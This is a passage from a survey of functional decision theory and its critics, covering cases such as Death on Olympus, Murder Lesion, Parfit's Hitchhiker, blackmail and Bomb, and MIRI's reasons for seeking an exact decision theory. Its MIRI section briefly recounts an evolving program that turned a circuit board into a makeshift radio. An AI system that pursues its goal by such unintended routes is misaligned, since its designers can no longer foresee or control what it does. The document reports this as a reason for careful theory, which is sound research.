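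Soares makes a similar point in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent argued that the original Damascus problem may be incoherent for a CDT agent, since she can't both have correct beliefs about where she will go and make the best response to them. Soares answered that "best response" means best by CDT's suppositions. By FDT's suppositions, the best response is to stay in Damascus, and an agent can stay there while correctly expecting to do so. He acknowledged that how to set up these suppositions is "the very point under contention".

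The argument about dominance therefore shows that FDT is consistent, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her mind. She will say that causal independence is what matters. She has also heard a similar objection about Newcomb's problem, where people who take the causally dominated option also end up richer. Someone who takes both boxes on grounds of dominance can refuse to climb Olympus on the same grounds. Olympus is harder for her in one way, because CDT has a stable verdict in Newcomb's problem but none here.

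In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues against causal dominance without mentioning algorithms, using another of Ahmed's cases in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or not, and either act is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, guarantees that she won't raise it. If she raises her arm, she wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she doesn't, she wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Raising her arm is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false, and she has no causal influence over which it is. But the proposition is false if she raises her arm, so she loses $1, and true if she doesn't, so she wins $1.

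Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, and concludes that the dominance principle should be restricted. In Kment's view, an agent should evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect. This amounts to following EDT if those facts determine what she does, and CDT if they don't. An agent who is unsure whether they do takes a weighted average of the two.

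This seems to favour the climb if Death's forecast rests on facts that fix where the agent will go, since she could then ignore the parts of the table in which he misses her. But Kment doesn't claim to resolve every problem case for CDT, and his account supports FDT only up to a point, because what it recommends depends on whether the past determines the agent's act. For FDT, it matters only whether the forecast depends on her algorithm, so FDT also recommends climbing when Death is merely very reliable.

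### Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares also discuss Psychopath Button, a case from Andy Egan in which an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. They think a CDT agent who deliberates will probably not press the button, and an FDT agent certainly won't, because part of being a psychopath is being disposed to make such decisions. If psychopathy instead bypassed the agent's reasoning, the case would resemble Murder Lesion, which Joyce discussed in 2012 and which might seem to be a counterexample to FDT.

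In Murder Lesion, an agent decides whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because the despot will take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

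If the agent's credence that she has the lesion is r, CDT values shooting at 10(1 − r) − 30r, or 10 − 40r. At the base rate of 20% this is 2, so she leans towards shooting. But leaning towards it is evidence of the lesion, and she reaches equilibrium when r is 25% and shooting is worth 0. Levinstein and Soares say that CDT agents will therefore shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation. This confuses her credence in the lesion with her probability of shooting, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only if the correlation is perfect. With the numbers given, two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and so do one in nineteen of those who don't. Her probability of shooting, s, then has to satisfy

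(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 0.25

which makes it about 32%. If people with and without the lesion behave at these rates, she loses about 5.4 on average. With a nearly perfect correlation she loses 7.5, the figure that Levinstein and Soares give. In both cases she does worse than someone who never shoots.

The story is incomplete for an FDT agent. FDT's output on given inputs is a mathematical fact, so a lesion can't change it. If FDT alone determined what everyone did, people with the same inputs would act alike whether or not they had the lesion, and the lesion wouldn't correlate with their choices. Since the story says it does, something else must sometimes determine what people do. In their 2017 exchange, MIRI noted that an FDT agent would make the description contradictory on some fairly natural readings of the case.

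Levinstein and Soares choose one of many ways to fill in the details. Everyone has either a shooting algorithm or an abstaining algorithm. With probability y, the shooting algorithm shoots automatically and the abstaining algorithm abstains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the shooting algorithm with probability x, and people without it have the abstaining algorithm with probability x. FDT's recommendation makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − y of cases, where the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Recommending "shoot" adds 2 in each such case, or 2 − 2y overall, while recommending "abstain" adds nothing. FDT therefore recommends shooting unless y is 1.

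For example, let y be 0.9 and x be 8/9. If FDT recommends abstaining, people shoot at the rates in Joyce's story, 80% with the lesion and 10% without, and the average result across the population is −4. If FDT recommends shooting, the rates rise to 90% and 20%, and the average improves to −3.8. Even so, those who shoot lose about 11 on average, while those who don't shoot lose nothing.

Levinstein and Soares admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. This is a reasonable defence, but they had just criticised CDT agents for doing predictably worse than people who never shoot, and a causal decision theorist could defend those agents in the same way. With the details filled in like this, CDT gives the same advice as FDT. The lesion doesn't affect what CDT recommends either, so an agent who learns that it recommends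 shooting learns nothing about whether she has the lesion. Her credence that she has it stays at 20%, shooting is still worth 2 to her, and so CDT still recommends it.

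## Whether agents who fare better are more rational: MIRI's argument and the replies

FDT agents can expect to get more than CDT agents in Random Coin and Death on Olympus. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that FDT agents are more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct theory is the one whose followers do best, a view that fits MIRI's purpose in seeking a decision theory.

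### MIRI's aims

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that testing a machine more intelligent than people isn't enough to make anyone confident in it, because it may meet situations its programmers never imagined. Researchers had once used a program to evolve an oscillating circuit, and the program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to define the best decision exactly, with a procedure that takes a description of the world and of an agent in it and picks out the agent's best act. No computer could run this procedure, but they thought that people who can't define the best decision in theory probably aren't ready to build machines that approximate it.

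A deterministic program only ever selects one act, so the definition has to specify what would happen if it selected another. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT and CDT both specify this wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. She almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray hits her brain, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. EDT tells her to take the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her.

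They think CDT goes wrong when an agent plays against a copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 each. The other player needn't be an exact copy. Suppose a machine plays against its programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy and will make the choice they predict. The machine then gets 1.8 on average if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects.

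Soares and Fallenstein also worried about extortion. Suppose a researcher who has a trading program's source code builds a virus that, once released, will cost them both $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the program is sure to pay. The researcher would therefore release it against a program that follows CDT, which would pay once the virus was out, but not against a program that would refuse.

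### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should judge how rational a decision theory is by how much utility its followers get. They count only "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand, not on how she reaches her decisions. They claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in all such problems.

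Levinstein and Soares support the emphasis on utility with cases in which both standard theories do badly. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay. If she follows either theory and knows it, she can't honestly make the promise, and the driver will almost certainly leave her to die, a loss she values at $1,000,000. An FDT agent would pay, so she almost always gets the ride.

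The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. FDT tells the agent to leave the $1,000 even when the million is visible. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to how the stories are told. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

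They apply the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she wrongly predicts this 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay always faces the demand and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent who has the letter in her hand and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, which seems to be a slip for 0.11%.)

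They restrict the comparison to fair problems because someone could reward or punish people for following a particular theory. If a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, FDT agents will be poorer, but this is no reason to think they make worse decisions. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

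But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness. Suppose someone punishes everyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet that agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unfair to the FDT agent, and that one should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting like her own copy. They don't know how to construct such matching problems in general, so their claim about all fair problems is a conjecture. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they don't know whether FDT is optimal, or exactly what optimality would be.

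### What counts as doing better

Schwarz, who recommended major revisions to their paper before the journal rejected it, argues that which agents fare better depends on how one measures success. In his version of blackmail, the agent can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain she will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, which Schwarz calls "insane". Among people who face the demand, CDT agents do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the many people whom the blackmailer leaves alone.

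Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should consider how the agent's decision theory affects which problems it will face. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally win by that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. He also thinks the engineer could build a CDT agent who cares about other people, or one too proud to give in to threats. Such an agent would cooperate with a twin or refuse a blackmailer for ordinary causal reasons. This advice is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't help an agent who already has selfish desires and wants to know how to satisfy them.

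In Schwarz's other example, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent in his place. A defender of FDT can answer that the CDT agent does well only because his father didn't follow CDT, since a father who did would not have had children. Still, Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here, and it is hard to see how an average could include people who were never born.

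Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, goes further and argues that comparisons of wealth always beg the question. Such comparisons are relevant only if everyone faces the same choice, and the theories disagree about what counts as the same choice. Suppose one agent sees $1,000,000 and $1,000 in two transparent boxes, and another sees one empty box and one with $1,000. Schwarz thinks they face different choices, so the first agent's wealth doesn't show that she chose better. Similarly, people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make them richer. FDT's supporters treat the two agents as facing one problem, because what is in the boxes depends on what each agent would do.

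A similar dispute arises over EDT. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. An EDT agent then bets on the Red Sox either way, because she would win $2 rather than $1 or lose $1 rather than $2. She loses 70 cents on average, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average. Ahmed answers that one should compare only agents with the same information. Schwarz replies that this assumes EDT's own standard.

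Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging theories by results and treats decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on it, and compares the results. If she varies the act in Newcomb's problem, the forecast stays fixed and taking both boxes does better. If she varies the theory that people follow, the forecast varies with it, and theories that recommend taking one box do better. In Greene's view, the two sides disagree about which of these to vary. Greene favours varying the theory, because it would be odd if being rational made people fare worse than others with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck.

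This approach also answers an objection to the daughter example. MacAskill says that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. That makes sense only if people who follow EDT are less likely to have the gene. Greene assumes that a person's theory, like her choice, has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so she would only lose the pleasure of smoking by following EDT.

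According to Greene, a fair test's rewards must not essentially refer to the theory an agent follows. Similarly, a trial would not show that a flu drug is useless if someone had poisoned every patient who took it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, and the game against the FDT agent's copy seems to meet it too, since its punishments depend only on what the players do. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test. So although Greene agrees that results are what matter, this defence gives little support to the claim that FDT never loses.

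### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He then describes a case in which FDT violates it.

In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left. The agent is the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict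 her choices again.

FDT tells her to take the left box. If her algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and she would avoid the $100 she would pay for taking the right box. FDT recommends "right" only if she would give more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning to death, since that is the point at which a one in a trillion trillion chance of it outweighs $100.

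This assumes that the simulated agent saw a bomb too. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the forecast would have depended only on what the agent does when there is no bomb, and FDT would let the real agent take the right box when she sees a bomb. But if the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, FDT's defenders have to accept that it recommends the left box.

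Demski accepts that an agent in Bomb should take the left box, and he uses updateless decision theory (UDT) to give a precise sense in which doing so is optimal. UDT is a close relative of FDT on which an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by the credences she had before observing anything (her prior). A policy specifies an act for each thing she might observe. Demski thinks that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that agents should be judged by how they do across everything that process might produce. In Bomb, the process almost never shows a live bomb to someone who would take the left box.

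MacAskill objected that an agent whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches would then have to choose avocado even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich objection, but it doesn't show why an agent who can see a bomb should still judge her options by her prior. UDT is optimal by that standard because following it means maximising exactly what the standard measures. Demski also limits the claim of optimality to single-player problems without logical uncertainty, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had concentrated on cases with such uncertainty.

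The MIRI employee who had edited the Damascus paper used a bet to attack the Guaranteed Payoffs principle itself. A good predictor offers to pay an agent $2 if she calls the toss of a fair coin correctly, and she owes the predictor $1 if she doesn't. Either of them can refuse to pay after losing, and the predictor will pay only if it predicts that the agent would pay if she lost. An agent who has lost knows that paying will just cost her $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to refuse. But the predictor will foresee this and won't pay her when she wins, so she gains nothing from the bet. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average.

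This reply is stronger than the employee's other comparison, which likens condemning FDT for Bomb to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. The passengers didn't know the plane would crash, whereas the agent in Bomb can see the bomb. The loser of the bet also knows what has happened, and many people would still think she should pay. MacAskill can agree that it is good to be someone who pays but deny that paying is itself rational. The employee conceded that the step from considering only what an act causes to considering everything connected with the decision needs a better justification than its supporters have given.

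### The best act and the best disposition

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of which decision procedure it is best to have. CDT and EDT answer the first question. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask which agents get the most utility, they are usually asking the second, and the answer depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be best to follow something else. In any world, the best procedure for humans would consist mostly of rough rules, because nobody can constantly calculate expected utilities.

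He proposes to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, each by its causal effects. Defecting against a twin can then be the right act, even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates when others can tell what sort of person one is. He thinks this "global" version of CDT achieves what FDT's supporters want.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation. A CDT agent who knew that a predictor was about to study her would bind herself to take one box, if she could. They doubt that a theory can be the correct account of rationality if it implies that people should stop following it. An FDT agent doesn't need to bind herself, because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act. Schwarz agrees that one should bind oneself before the prediction, but points out that doing so turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and has no decision left to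 make. In his view, the benefits of binding oneself don't show what someone who still has a decision to make should do.

Global CDT also can't justify everything FDT recommends. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent was born, no disposition the agent adopts can affect the forecast. Greene's defence has the same limit, because Greene counts such cases as tests of whatever produced the agent, not of the agent's decision theory. To defend taking the left box in this version of Bomb, FDT's supporters have to appeal to subjunctive dependence, which causal decision theorists reject.

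### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has continued mainly on blogs and forums. In August 2025 a defender of FDT blamed many of the criticisms on confusion about Newcomb-like problems. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which repeats the objections about counterpossibles and about identifying algorithms, and defends MacAskill's verdict on Bomb.

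The post also has a case that doesn't depend on a rare prediction error. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent only if it predicts that she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. FDT recommends cutting it off, though by then she has been awake for decades and gains nothing by it. In Bomb, FDT's supporters can say that FDT agents almost never come to harm. Here nearly every FDT agent who wakes up loses a leg. But the case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000, so anyone who thinks it irrational to cut off the leg needs either to explain why paying the driver is rational or to deny that it is.

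One reader replied that the blogger wants a theory that never requires an agent to do something silly in the situation she is in, while Yudkowsky wants the algorithm that gets the most utility overall. The blogger answered that only the first is a theory of rational action, and that one wrong verdict refutes such a theory, even if the case is rare.

According to the post, "literally zero" academic decision theorists accept FDT, though this is the blogger's own count and not the result of a survey. A commenter objected that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and research organisations outside universities, and that a good share of them accept some version of FDT, but gave no figures.

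The count was originally one, because the blogger had assumed that Levinstein accepted the theory. A comment under the 2026 post, evidently by Levinstein, explains the correction. Its writer agrees that it was reasonable to attribute FDT to someone who had co-written a paper arguing for it, but says that he doesn't privately hold the view. He is also surprised that so many people in online discussions regard it as a mature theory. An undated University of Illinois staff profile, *Ben Levinstein*, calls him a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". In their 2024 paper on EDT, Isaacs and Levinstein defend FDT against the charge of managing the news but set aside its "merits or demerits". None of this weakens the argument in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but the paper is not reliable evidence of what Levinstein now believes.

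In July 2026 another forum contributor proposed that FDT's supporters treat it as a theory of commitment and stop presenting it as a rival to CDT and EDT. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. The contributor suggested making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who keeps this commitment will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and even take the left box in Bomb, without having to believe that these acts are rational at the time.

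This explains why a sensible person might want to act as FDT recommends, but it doesn't settle which commitments are good, since EDT and CDT can disagree about that too. The causal reason for committing also applies only before the forecast is made. A CDT agent who could bind herself before Death wrote in his appointment book would commit to staying in Damascus, and to buying the random coin if someone offered it. Once Death has written the entry, binding herself can't change it, so she needs some other reason to act as if she had committed earlier.
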